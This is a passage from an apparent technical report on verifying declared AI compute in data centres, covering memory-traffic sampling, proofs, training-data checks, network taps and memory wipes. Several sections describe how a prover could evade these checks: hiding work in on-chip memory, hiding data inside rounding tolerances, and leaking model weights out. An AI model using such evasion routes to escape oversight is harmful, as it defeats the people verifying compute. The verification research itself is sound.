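Ong and colleagues chose the largest numbers because rounding affects those least, but random memory samples would include many small ones. In one test, the exponents agreed for 99.2% of the 64 largest activations but only 91.5% of all 4,096. Those differences had built up over the whole model, though, so a verifier who recomputes a single kernel from known inputs should see smaller ones.

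### False alarms in a large data centre

Suppose that 100,000 chips each undergo 4.05 million checks per day, the number in the earlier one-chip example, and that a check wrongly fails one true entry in a million. An entirely honest prover would then set off

100,000 × 4,050,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 405,000

false alarms per day. To reduce that to one per day, the error rate would have to be about one in 400 billion.

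The verifier could sort the alarms using the theoretical and measured limits. If a sampled value is outside the worst-case theoretical limit, no order of addition could have produced it from the logged inputs at the stated precision. The cause must be a false entry, a mistake in matching the sample to the log, or faulty hardware. The theoretical limit would need to account for tensor cores cutting off some digits instead of rounding them, and for the final rounding when a result is written in BF16. If the value is inside the theoretical limit but outside the measured one, rounding could explain it, though such a large error would be unusual.

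Those unclear cases need a second, more exact check, such as simulating the logged kernel step by step or rerunning it on the same type of chip. Rechecking all 405,000 alarms would take about 440 GB of inputs per day, at 1.08 MB per sample, which is one-millionth of what the first round needs. If the second check wrongly failed one in 1,000, 405 false alarms would remain each day. This assumes the two checks fail independently, which they would not if the log listed the wrong kernel version. A false entry that failed the first check could also pass the second.

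The verifier can also judge a claim by the number of alarms instead of reacting to each one. *DiFR* (2025) takes this approach to language-model outputs. Its basic version tests 5,000 to 10,000 tokens as a single batch, so it cannot identify which response in the batch was wrong.

For memory samples, suppose the verifier spreads 4.05 million daily checks over the whole building, still with one false alarm per million checks. An accurate log would produce about four alarms a day, and a log that was wrong on one operation in a million would produce about eight. If the verifier acted only on days with ten or more alarms, it would wrongly accuse an honest prover on just under 1% of days but catch the false log on 30% of days. Without false alarms, the verifier would catch the false log on 98% of days with the same sample.

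More data would make up most of this loss. Over ten days, the expected numbers are about 40 for a true log and 81 for the false one, and a threshold of 57 would catch the false log more than 99% of the time with less than a 1% risk of a false accusation. A more serious falsehood would take less data to detect. A log that was wrong on five operations in a million would exceed the daily threshold of ten more than 99.9% of the time.

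These figures also assume that false alarms occur independently, but a single unrecorded library update could cause thousands at once. Yao and colleagues expect new chips and kernels to cause some unfounded disputes, and suggest measuring new limits for each configuration. If the failures all come from one kernel and disappear when the verifier recomputes the values with the correct version, the log was probably incomplete. If no plausible kernel reproduces the values, the log probably describes the wrong data or the wrong calculation.

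### Deviations within the tolerance

A tolerance for rounding differences would do little to hide a secret training run, because a different calculation would usually produce numbers much further from the predicted ones than rounding could explain. Smaller departures from the declared work are harder to detect.

The batch size could reveal that a server was processing more requests than its log listed. Cankaya tested whether a verifier with an H100 could detect changes in work done on an A100. Changing the attention method altered the results about ten times as much as changing the chip did when the model processed a prompt. Changing the batch size altered them no more than changing the chip did, so any tolerance that allowed for the different chip would also hide a different batch size. On identical hardware, a different batch size often changes the results, but not if the chip adds the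 numbers in the same order for both sizes.

A prover could also send hidden information within the tolerance allowed for rounding. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that even when a verifier replays a model's outputs, this tolerance leaves about 0.1 bits per token unchecked, enough to hide 12.5 kilobytes in a million tokens.

Yao and colleagues tested whether small deviations can add up to a different answer. They used an optimisation method to search for changes that altered the model's output while staying within the limit at every operation. Within the tripled measured limits, no attempt succeeded, and on average the attempts moved Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, about 10% of the way towards a different next token. Under the looser theoretical limits, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded with the version that assumes independent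 errors, and up to 12.6% with the worst-case version. The results support tight measured limits, but they cover only one method of attack and only single predictions by finished models in 32-bit arithmetic.

Training gives small deviations more time to grow, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image model on three types of GPU with the same data order and random seed, and its accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%. These differences were unintended. Nobody appears to have tested how far deliberate deviations could steer a long training run while staying within such limits.

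A verifier could detect a small constant shift by averaging the differences instead of checking each one against a limit. If ordinary rounding errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their average approaches zero as the sample grows. A constant shift of one-tenth of the errors' standard deviation would then reach five standard errors after 2,500 numbers, or about 80 memory samples. Deviations that varied in sign could still average to zero.

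## Do correct samples show that the whole computation ran as declared?

Even if every check were perfect, with no rounding errors or false alarms, matches on all the samples would show only that few steps in the log are false. Even one false step can change the result of everything after it.

In a computation of a trillion logged steps, each using the output of the one before, one wrong step halfway through would make half the logged values differ from those of an honest run, including the final result. Only that step would fail a check, because the verifier recomputes each sampled step from its logged inputs, and every later step is correct given those inputs. A million random samples would have a one-in-a-million chance of including the wrong step. For a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to check 950 billion different steps, nearly the whole computation.

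The million matches still make it unlikely that more than about 3 million of the trillion steps are false. Whether that bound is tight enough depends on the claim being checked.

### Robust and fragile claims

The operator of the disputed data centre might claim that at least 99% of the logged work went into serving the named model. This claim is robust because three million false steps would change the share by just 0.0003 percentage points, which would matter only if the real share were almost exactly 99%. A claim that a model was trained on exactly the declared data is fragile, because one false step could make it untrue.

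| Claim about the logged work | Could one false step make it untrue? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of steps belonged to serving | Only if the share is right at the limit | About 300 matching samples, if the log shows only serving |
| The named model answered nearly all requests | No | Matching samples from a few hundred random requests |
| The named model gave this particular answer | Yes | Recomputing that answer |
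| This final model came from exactly this data | Yes | Repeating the whole run, or a proof that covers every step |

Fragile claims can matter a lot for safety. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training on as few as 100 examples removed a model's safety training. At 1,000 tokens each, those examples would be one part in 100 million of a 10-trillion-token training run.

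### When an error spreads

Suppose the log lists only approved documents, but the run used those 100 examples in place of some of them. At four bytes per token, the examples would fill 6,250 memory operations of 64 bytes. The chips would compute their later results correctly from these tokens, so if the verifier accepted the prover's intermediate values as inputs to its checks, only those 6,250 operations would fail. A chiplet that sampled one operation in a billion would have about a 6 in a million chance of recording any of them.

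The error would spread much further if the verifier started from the committed dataset and worked forward. The approved documents would give different activations, gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) and new weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters at about 810 gigabytes. Writing them all once takes 12.7 billion operations, and the chiplet would record about 13 of these. If most of the written blocks differed from the predicted ones, the verifier would almost certainly notice.

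However, all the other training steps would also contain sampled operations, and the verifier would have to recompute each step in full to check them, so it would end up repeating the entire run. If it repeated only part of the run, its chance of finding one false step would equal the share it repeated. In the trillion-step example, the prover might commit to a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A verifier that replayed 1,000 of these stretches would repeat a million steps and again have a one in a million chance. Replaying a stretch after the false step would not reveal the error, because its opening checkpoint would already contain the wrong value.

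Serving a chatbot is easier to check than training one. Each answer starts from the same fixed weights, so the verifier can recompute one answer without repeating the others. An error in one answer does not affect other answers unless its text goes into a later prompt. Running a different model, however, would cause mismatches in nearly every answer. Errors can also disappear, for example if the next step multiplies the wrong value by zero.

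### Encoding the whole computation

In the 1990s, computer scientists found a mathematical solution to the problem of the single false step. According to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, a prover can rewrite the record of a computation so that a verifier needs to read only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The verifier always accepts a correct record and rejects a false one at least half the time, however long the computation was. Repeating the test makes the chance of accepting a false record as small as the verifier likes.

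Many practical versions use polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. A trillion logged values determine a polynomial of degree less than a trillion, and the prover could write out its values at 4 trillion points. If one logged value changed, the new polynomial would differ from the old one at more than three-quarters of those points. Comparing the two polynomials at 20 random points would miss the change less than once in a trillion times.

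The verifier has no correct copy to compare with, so the encoding has to include the rule for each step. Suppose the rule is to square the previous value, and let A be the polynomial that passes through the logged values, so that A(i) is the value at position i. Then define

C(x) = A(x + 1) − A(x)²

If all N steps are correct, C is zero at x = 1, 2, …, N. It must then be a multiple of

Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2) … (x − N)

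which means that some polynomial Q satisfies C(x) = Q(x)Z(x). The prover commits to A and Q, and the verifier tests this equation at a random point. If even one step is false, C is not a multiple of Z, and no choice of Q works. The two sides are then different polynomials of degree at most 2N, so they agree at no more than 2N points. With a trillion steps and about 2¹²⁸ possible points, the false log would pass less than once in 10²⁶ attempts. The verifier also needs further random tests to make sure that the prover committed to polynomials of limited degree.

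Freivalds' test does something similar for a single matrix product. The PCP theorem's guarantee depends on an encoding that ordinary memory traffic doesn't have. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention the theorem as background to their plan for checking random parts of a training run, but in their protocol the trainer commits to the matrices without encoding them, so the guarantee does not apply. The auditor checks 4,605 random entries of a matrix product. If 1% of the entries were wrong, this check would miss the error only about once in 10²⁰ times. If just one entry out of 8.4 million were wrong, it would miss the error more than 99.9% of the time.

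Encoding all the memory traffic would take a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a scheme that took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to one polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients and prove a statement about it. The polynomial involved about 1.1 gigabytes of data, which an H100 can move to or from memory in 0.4 milliseconds. At the scheme's speed, encoding one second of an H100's full memory traffic would take the processor about 15 days. A design for reprogrammable chips made the proving up to 65 times faster, which would reduce this to five or six hours at best.

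### Random paths through a model

Anchuri and colleagues avoid the encoding and rely on a property of neural networks instead. Their protocol lets a customer check that a cloud provider answered a query with the promised model. The provider commits to the model's weights in advance. After answering, it also commits to the trace, meaning all the activations it computed on the way to the answer. Both commitments are Merkle trees. The customer picks a random number j in the output layer and checks that

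aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where the aᵢ are the activations that feed into aⱼ, the wᵢⱼ are the committed weights, and φ is a fixed function. It then picks one of the aᵢ at random, checks that in the same way, and continues back to the input.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated activations, much as a memory sampler would. In their experiments, differences between models usually appeared only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often miss them. A path covers every layer and ends at the query, which the provider can't alter.

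The security argument assumes "trace separation", meaning that if two models give sufficiently different outputs for a query, their traces almost always differ by at least a certain amount. If this assumption fails with probability ε₁, and the path test misses a difference that large with probability ε₂, a substituted model goes undetected with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. Anchuri and colleagues support the assumption with experiments and say a formal proof would need more theory.

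One experiment used two versions of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one that distinguished dogs from cats and one that distinguished dogs from squirrels. Across 50 random paths for each of 3,522 dog pictures, the average difference along a path was never below 0.070. The researchers also compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 25 texts. The weight matrices differed by only about 5% on average. The activations differed by about 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks and 0.267 in the last.

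On a consumer graphics card, the protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace of Llama-2-7B, whereas zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system, took 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation. The sampled proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it reveals some of the model's weights and activations.

These results are good evidence against a provider that simply runs another model. Its weights would differ from the committed ones in nearly every layer, so false steps would occur all along the path. The evidence about forged traces is weaker. In one test, the researchers tried to reconstruct Llama's activations with an optimisation method, and the difference from the true activations never fell below 0.373 in about 3.5 million path evaluations. But this figure measures how far the forged activations are from the honest ones, while the protocol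 checks whether each activation follows from the ones before it. In the trillion-step example, half the values are far from the honest ones, but only one step fails.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. If a false trace breaks the rule at a single activation in a layer of N, one random path has at most a 1/N chance of finding it. For a layer of 4,096 activations, the main width of Llama-2-7B, that chance is at most 0.024%. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 12,300 paths. If each path needed its own 3.4-megabyte proof, the proofs would total 42 gigabytes. They leave full protection against arbitrary false traces as an open problem.

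They also describe how a verifier can find a single false step with little computation if two parties run the whole workload and at least one is honest. The verifier compares the two records at the halfway point. If the records agree there, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. By repeating this on the half that contains the disagreement, the verifier can find the first disputed step out of a trillion in about 40 rounds and recompute it. Between rival states, however, the prover would have to let another party run its confidential model, and that party would need enough chips to repeat the work.

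### Checking the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to test the claim that a model was trained on particular data. The prover gives the verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. Retraining every segment between checkpoints would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier retrains only a few and checks all of them with a test that needs less computation.

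The cheaper test uses the fact that a model temporarily memorises what it has just seen. For a data point d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a piece of data, d. If the prover trained on d during a segment, the memorisation score for d should jump between the checkpoints before and after that segment. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, memorisation was on average highest at the checkpoint right after the segment in which the data was used.

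The verifier can also estimate how much of the declared data the prover left out. It measures the same jump for unseen data and finds the level that only the lowest 10% fall below. If the prover had left out all the declared training data, about 10% of it would also fall below that level. If only 2% does, the prover left out at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the segment.

This test uses a lasting effect of each training step, so it can expose an invented checkpoint without repeating the training. It cannot check for memorisation of data that the verifier does not have, so detecting secretly added data depends on retraining or other checks. Choi and colleagues also require the prover to derive the starting weights and the data order from the dataset, to stop it from designing false data to fit a finished model. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used for training. But Choi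 and colleagues say that any method that adds so little computation will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, and that their methods are not provably robust.

Later work has mostly checked the training steps or the finished model. *SciCheck* and *ReplayAudit* repeat randomly chosen parts of a run. Xia and colleagues' system for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) commits to intermediate results and later repeats sampled blocks in trusted hardware. It slowed training by 11–36% and stored 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 samples with a 14-billion-parameter model. Another system proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The work it requires does not depend on the length of the training run, but it does not show which data produced the model.

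### What zero-knowledge proofs cost now

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step of a calculation, so it could support a fragile claim without revealing the weights. Xia and colleagues collected the proving times that the developers of such systems report:

| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Reported proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One A100 |
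| A whole generated text | 270 million | 0.69–0.94 seconds per token | Server processor |
| Generated text | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token | One H100 |
| One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds | One A100 |
| Most of an audit of a finished model on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | One A100 |

The 31-billion-parameter figure comes from a company's blog post that has not been peer reviewed. The reported speed per token is about 20 times that of the 13-billion-parameter result, for a model more than twice the size. If independent tests confirm this speed, proving the answers of medium-sized models could soon become routine.

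Training is harder to prove. Xia and colleagues ran one of the fine-tuning systems themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving a single step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens, 5,000 times as long as the step itself, and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens, 11,100 times as long. This kind of fine-tuning changes only a small added set of weights, while pretraining changes all of a model's weights. Memory is also a constraint, since a step for a 13-billion-parameter model used 56 gigabytes, too much for a 40-gigabyte A100.

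The proofs also have gaps. Most describe a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, while the chips calculated in floating point. Xia and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can choose weights that make a large model equivalent to a much smaller one, so a valid proof would not show that the provider did a large model's work. Software errors can create gaps too. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified, a proof still passed after someone changed the weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

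### Proving only sampled steps

Once the prover has committed to its records, the verifier could ask for proofs of randomly chosen steps only. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes random sampling from committed records. Its tentative first choice is to check the samples in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they mature.

The computing needed for these proofs already looks manageable for the disputed data centre. If one 803-second proof could check an answer, 300 proofs a day would occupy about three A100s. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 215 A100s, or 0.2% of the chips in a building with 100,000. If all 300 proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the logged answers came from another model.

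For training, the time needed for proofs depends on how much each proof covers. Suppose a run has a million steps and proving a step takes 10,000 times as long as running it. Proving 300 whole steps would take three times as long as the run. But a step usually processes many texts at once. If each step processed 2,000 texts and each proof covered only one, 300 proofs would take 0.15% as long as the run. The verifier would also need to check how the chips combined the results.

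A proof could also cover a single sampled memory operation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one floating-point multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the basic equations in such a proof. The 64-byte write in the earlier example needs 524,288 multiplications, so it would take about 47 million constraints. They also estimate that showing that a value belongs to a committed record takes 1,500 constraints. If each of the 540,672 input numbers needed its own path through the Merkle tree, this would add 811 million constraints, 17 times as many as the arithmetic. The total number of constraints would therefore depend heavily on how the prover grouped the numbers in its commitments.

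Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this plan would raise the trainer's costs for a full training run by 2–10%, mostly because the chips would have to calculate reproducibly. They expect the proofs themselves to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget. The system does not exist yet, and they call proving the backward pass of training at a meaningful scale the riskiest part of their roadmap.

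The protocol also links the steps: the committed output of one layer must be the committed input of the next, and each set of weights must follow from the previous set. A proof checks these links only for the steps it covers. Proving sampled steps therefore gives private and reliable evidence about those steps, but doesn't change the chance of finding a single false step. Proving every step in the example would take as much computation as 10,000 training runs.

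### Can a false log become harder to maintain?

Petrie and Aarne raise this problem in Project 3 of their research plan, which aims to produce an accurate compute graph. They ask whether checks could make falsification harder with each operation, so that a prover could not succeed with a single patch to its data.

Serving a fixed model already largely has this property. If the chips hold different weights from those in the log, every request reads them again, and each read contradicts the log. In training, however, the weights are supposed to change, so once a false step has produced new weights, later steps only have to be consistent with those.

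The offline memory checks described earlier come closer to what Petrie and Aarne want, because one wrong read causes a mismatch that later correct operations do not repair. But the checks would not reveal a wrong calculation.

Project 3 also covers how hard it would be to falsify the whole compute graph if memory readings were unreliable but network traffic records were accurate. The difficulty depends on the kind of falsehood. An invented log would have to account for every recorded message, so it would get harder to construct as the run went on. But if a real run departed from its log at one step, the later messages would follow from what the chips actually did, and only that step would contradict the log.

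Petrie and Aarne also ask whether putting the guarantee processor at the HBM would greatly improve the defence. It would strengthen robust claims by giving the verifier many more values, and more reliable ones, but it would not make one false operation in a trillion much easier to find.

They also ask about a prover that is willing to change part of its workload during the run to appear compliant. The more of the log matches the chips' activity, the more of the declared work the chips must have done. If every logged step were correct, any undeclared work would have needed extra time or chips.

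## Which computation leaves no trace in the sampled memory?

An accelerator can't do arithmetic directly on data in HBM. It first copies the data into small, fast memories on its own die, and a chiplet beneath the memory stack observes only the copying. If the accelerator calculates something and discards the result before the next write to HBM, the calculation produces no memory operation and cannot appear in any sample.

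### Memory on the accelerator die

On an H100, registers hold the numbers the arithmetic units are currently using, each compute unit has a block of shared memory, and a larger L2 cache serves the whole chip. Together these hold about 120 megabytes, and the HBM holds nearly 700 times as much.

| Chip | On-chip memory | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 120 MB | 80 GB |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | roughly 250 MB | 288 GB |
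| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | none |
| Groq's first inference chip | 230 MB | none |

Programmers use on-chip memory to avoid slow reads and writes to HBM. A fused kernel carries out several steps in a row and writes only the last result to HBM, so the intermediate results don't appear in HBM traffic. In attention, these can be much larger than the inputs and output. One attention head takes a query, a key and a value matrix, often with 128 numbers per token in each. It scores every token against every other, so a text of 8,192 tokens gives 67 million scores, or 134 megabytes in BF16. If separate kernels wrote the scores to HBM, read them back to normalise them, wrote them again and read them once more, they would move 537 megabytes for the scores alone. FlashAttention, a widely used fused kernel, computes the scores in small tiles on the chip and discards them. It moves only the inputs and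 the output to or from HBM, about 8.4 megabytes if each is moved once.

The verifier can still check those scores indirectly, because the output depends on them. Recomputing 64 bytes of output requires one row of queries, all the keys and 32 columns of values, or about 2.6 megabytes of data. A match is evidence that the kernel performed the logged calculation, but it does not rule out other computation while the data was on the chip.

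Results can also pass from one kernel to the next without reaching HBM. In the report's first example, Y takes up 4 megabytes, so it could stay in the L2 cache until the next kernel reads it. The verifier therefore cannot treat one missing read or write as proof that a log entry is false, but it can test many entries together. Reading the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model once takes 12.7 billion memory operations. At a sampling rate of one in a billion, 1,000 logged passes that read the weights from HBM should yield about 12,700 samples. If the chiplets recorded none, the passes did not happen as logged.

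A large training run would not fit in an H100's on-chip memory. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, so 120 megabytes of on-chip memory would be enough for only 7.5 million parameters. Some other work does fit. For example, a search that repeatedly hashes small inputs could run for hours with almost no HBM traffic.

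Chips that work mainly from on-chip memory have no HBM for a chiplet to observe. Operators often spread one model over many of these chips. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would fill at least 305 of Groq's chips. The activations would then travel over the links between chips, so a verifier would have to sample those links or put a monitor inside each chip.

### Why bytes are a poor measure of work

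Even when work passes through HBM, the amount of traffic is weak evidence of the amount of arithmetic. The ratio between the two is called arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from memory.

Multiplying two n by n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. In BF16, the two inputs and the output take up 3n² × 2 bytes, so if each number crosses once, the intensity is

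2n³ / 6n² = n/3

For n = 8,192, this is about 2,700 operations per byte. Multiplying the same matrix by a single column takes 2n² operations but still requires reading all 2n² bytes of the matrix, so it performs only about 1 operation per byte.

A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations and move 3 terabytes per second needs at least 333 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. The large product is well above that level, so arithmetic limits its speed. The matrix-vector product is far below it, and the arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for data. If the chip spends equal time on each, the split looks like this:

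| | 8,192-cube product | Matrix-vector product |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per byte | about 2,700 | about 1 |
| Traffic while running | 0.37 TB per second | 3 TB per second |
| Arithmetic while running | 10¹⁵ operations per second | 3 × 10¹² operations per second |
| Share of all traffic | 11% | 89% |
| Share of all arithmetic | 99.7% | 0.3% |

These are calculated limits. Real kernels read some blocks more than once and run below full speed, which narrows the gap.

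The difference matters for the disputed data centre because training relies on large matrix products, while generating text for one user at a time is close to a matrix-vector product. Servers handle many users together, which raises the intensity to roughly 64 operations per byte for a batch of 64. Even so, a random memory operation is more likely to come from serving than serving's share of chip time would suggest.

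That alone would not hide a large training run. If training took half of each chip's time and supplied 11% of the traffic, about 26 samples would give a 95% chance of catching some of that traffic. Work that takes little time is harder to detect. If large products occupied 1% of the time and matrix-vector products the rest, the large products would make up 0.12% of the traffic but 77% of the arithmetic. The verifier would need about 2,400 samples for the same chance of catching one.

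Upper bounds also need care, because a small share of the traffic can account for a larger share of the arithmetic. In the equal-time example, if 299 matches had limited the false share of the traffic to about 1%, and all the false traffic belonged to the large products, it would account for about 9% of the arithmetic.

### Sampling by time or by kernel

The chiplet could pick random moments instead of random operations and record the first operation after each. A kernel's chance of being selected would then depend mainly on how long it ran. In the example where large products take 1% of the time, the verifier would need 299 samples instead of 2,400. The upper bound would also apply to chip time. In the equal-time example, 1% of the time accounts for about 2% of the arithmetic, even at the chip's full speed.

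Recording the next memory operation works less well when two kernels run at once, because that operation probably belongs to whichever kernel moves more data. If there is no memory traffic for a while, the next operation may belong to a later kernel. Because a long gap in traffic is also evidence, the chiplet should record how long it waited.

The verifier could also weight each sample by the arithmetic intensity of the kernel the log lists for it. A sample from the large product would then count about 2,700 times as much as one from the matrix-vector product. A few heavily weighted samples could dominate the result, so the verifier would need more samples for a precise estimate. The weights also depend on the prover's log, and if an entry is false, the kernel that actually ran might have a quite different intensity.

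Choosing kernels directly from the log avoids the uneven weights, but the memory sample may contain nothing from a chosen kernel. The 8,192-cube product makes 6.3 million memory operations, so a chiplet that sampled one in a billion would have only a 0.6% chance of recording anything from a given run. This method also misses any kernel that the log omits.

### Work missing from the log

Completeness here means that no computation is missing from the log. The verifier could require every sampled write to match a log entry. An undeclared job has to store its weights or results somewhere, and any sampled write that could not be predicted from the log would fail the check. The same rule should apply to reads, because a job may read far more than it writes.

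Even when a chip's operator is honest, some of its memory traffic belongs to no kernel. Drivers clear memory, network cards deliver data, and error-correction circuits may reread stored values. If the log did not cover this housekeeping, the verifier would have to tolerate some unexplained operations. On a chip moving 3 terabytes per second, a tolerance of 0.1% would allow 3 gigabytes of unexplained traffic each second. At 2,700 operations per byte, that traffic could support computation using 0.8% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Across 100,000 chips, this would equal the full output of about 820 chips, more than the 314 H100s that Shavit estimated could complete a run the size of Chinchilla-280B in a year. Real training performs fewer operations per byte, so this is an upper limit, but it shows why housekeeping needs its own log entries.

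The verifier can also add up how long the logged kernels should have taken and compare the total with the time the chips were available. If the logged kernels accounted for 90% of that time in a building of 100,000 chips, the remainder would be equivalent to 10,000 chips working full time. The chips might have been idle, slow or busy with something undeclared. Samples from the gaps would show whether data was moving to or from memory, but they could not distinguish an idle chip from one working entirely in its registers.

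Electrical measurements could help detect such computation, because arithmetic draws power wherever its data is stored. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested a monitor that learned only from recordings of idle time and declared serving. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, if those recordings had included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

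Measuring *how much* hidden work took place is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a power record cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format. Their measurements on A100s gave 1.16 in the worst case, which is above 1 because hidden work might use a faster format than the declared work. A schedule they designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41. With further restrictions and the ability to repeat the declared work under the observed conditions, the upper bound fell to 0.059. If that bound held across 100,000 chips, it would still leave room for hidden work equal to the capacity of 5,900 chips. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm but memory samples could support.

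Sampling memory traffic also can't detect data that sits unused in memory. The log could account for 50 of an H100's 80 gigabytes while the other 30 held the weights of an undeclared model. As long as no program read or wrote those weights, they would cause no traffic and could not appear in a sample. The verifier would have to inspect that memory to learn what it held, or overwrite it to erase whatever was there.

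Computation on chips without a monitor leaves no trace in the sample. A verifier with clean samples from 95,000 monitored chips can't use them to tell what another 5,000 unmonitored chips are doing, whether those are in the next room or another country.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A hidden computation is of little use to its operator if nobody can get the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore proposes network taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps produce hashes that the prover must later match from its stored data. The verifier need not challenge every record, according to the paper.

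Tapping outside links extends the evidence to results from calculations that never touched HBM. For example, if the operator used a secretly trained model to answer outside users, the verifier could replay some of those answers with the declared model and find that they did not match. The taps also need no access to the accelerator.

The design does not rely on a chip that both sides trust. Passive glass splitters copy the optical signal, so the prover can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else reaches the verifier. Another device rewrites free fields in the network headers and releases packets on a fixed schedule, since header fields and timing could both carry hidden messages. When these rewrites need random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the outcome.

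Storing a year of network traffic looks affordable. The paper assumes 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with a wasteful 200 bytes of network data per token. That would come to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million of hard drives. The paper estimates that this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The design targets the removal of results rather than the hidden work itself. A training run could finish without creating any unusual outside traffic if its model stayed inside the building. The paper estimates that, for 200,000 GPUs at full output, the tolerance for rounding could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to carry a one-terabyte model out in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of that leakage. The design also requires a physical perimeter that blocks radio signals and unmonitored cables, and nobody has yet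 tested the complete device.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a wider system built around such taps. For serving, the monitored boundary would go around pods of a few hundred accelerators, so that the very heavy traffic between neighbouring chips stays inside it. Training would need either a boundary around the whole training cluster or much faster taps on the cluster's internal links.

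The draft rejects the idea behind Petrie's chiplet, that rival states could come to trust the same chip. It would instead give the evidence to at least three separate computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. The computers would release a verdict only if they agreed. Memory checks are optional in this system because most need a probe close to the memory, which makes them more complex and expensive to install than taps.

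The draft also proposes to simulate how much memory, bandwidth and arithmetic the declared work should use, then compare this with how much the chips produced. This proposal bears most directly on unexplained chip time, but the draft offers no results and refers to work not yet published. Taps alone don't show what a chip did between receiving an input and returning an output. Memory samples could supply evidence from that interval, but only if both sides trusted the device that took them, and the draft tries to avoid needing such a device.

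### Wiping the memory

A secret training run that lasts for months has to keep its weights somewhere. If the verifier could periodically force the prover to overwrite all its memory, the run would lose its progress unless the prover restored the weights from outside through the tapped network. Such wipes would therefore erase dormant data, which memory samples cannot detect.

The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun to test the idea, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine uses it to compute enough data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations, with a deadline for each answer. A machine that had kept something else in one of those locations would have to recompute the missing value and would miss the deadline. In the test settings, the processor could compute 40,900 hashes within the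 one-millisecond deadline, but recomputing a value would take at least 65,536.

Amodo ran its tests on a server with H200 GPUs. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) as one long calculation would have taken an estimated 61 hours, so the engineers split the memory into pieces and filled them in parallel. From the measured speeds, they estimate that wiping a GB200 tray, which holds four Blackwell GPUs, would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take over 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disk storage. The drive they tested was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged only about 160 when they filled it. No one has yet wiped a GB200 tray this way.

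A weekly 43-minute wipe would take up about 0.4% of the available time. A monthly wipe that included the disks would take up more than 3%, above the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne guessed developers would tolerate. samdorey suggests writing to several disks in parallel, or moving storage out of the trays.

All connected memory has to be full at the same moment, or data could move from one device to another during the wipe. This includes the memory in network switches, which the tests did not cover. The operating system and drivers also need some space, which Amodo expects to keep below one gibibyte per system. Over the 25,000 trays of a building with 100,000 GPUs, that could add up to 27 terabytes, 33 times the size of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights. The verifier would need some other way to confirm what that space contained. A wipe also doesn't show what ran before it, so it would miss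 a job that started and finished between two wipes.

### Timing an untrusted chip

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to detect activity on a GPU without trusting the GPU or its server. An outside challenger sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and times the response. If another program is using the same circuits or memory, the answer should arrive late.

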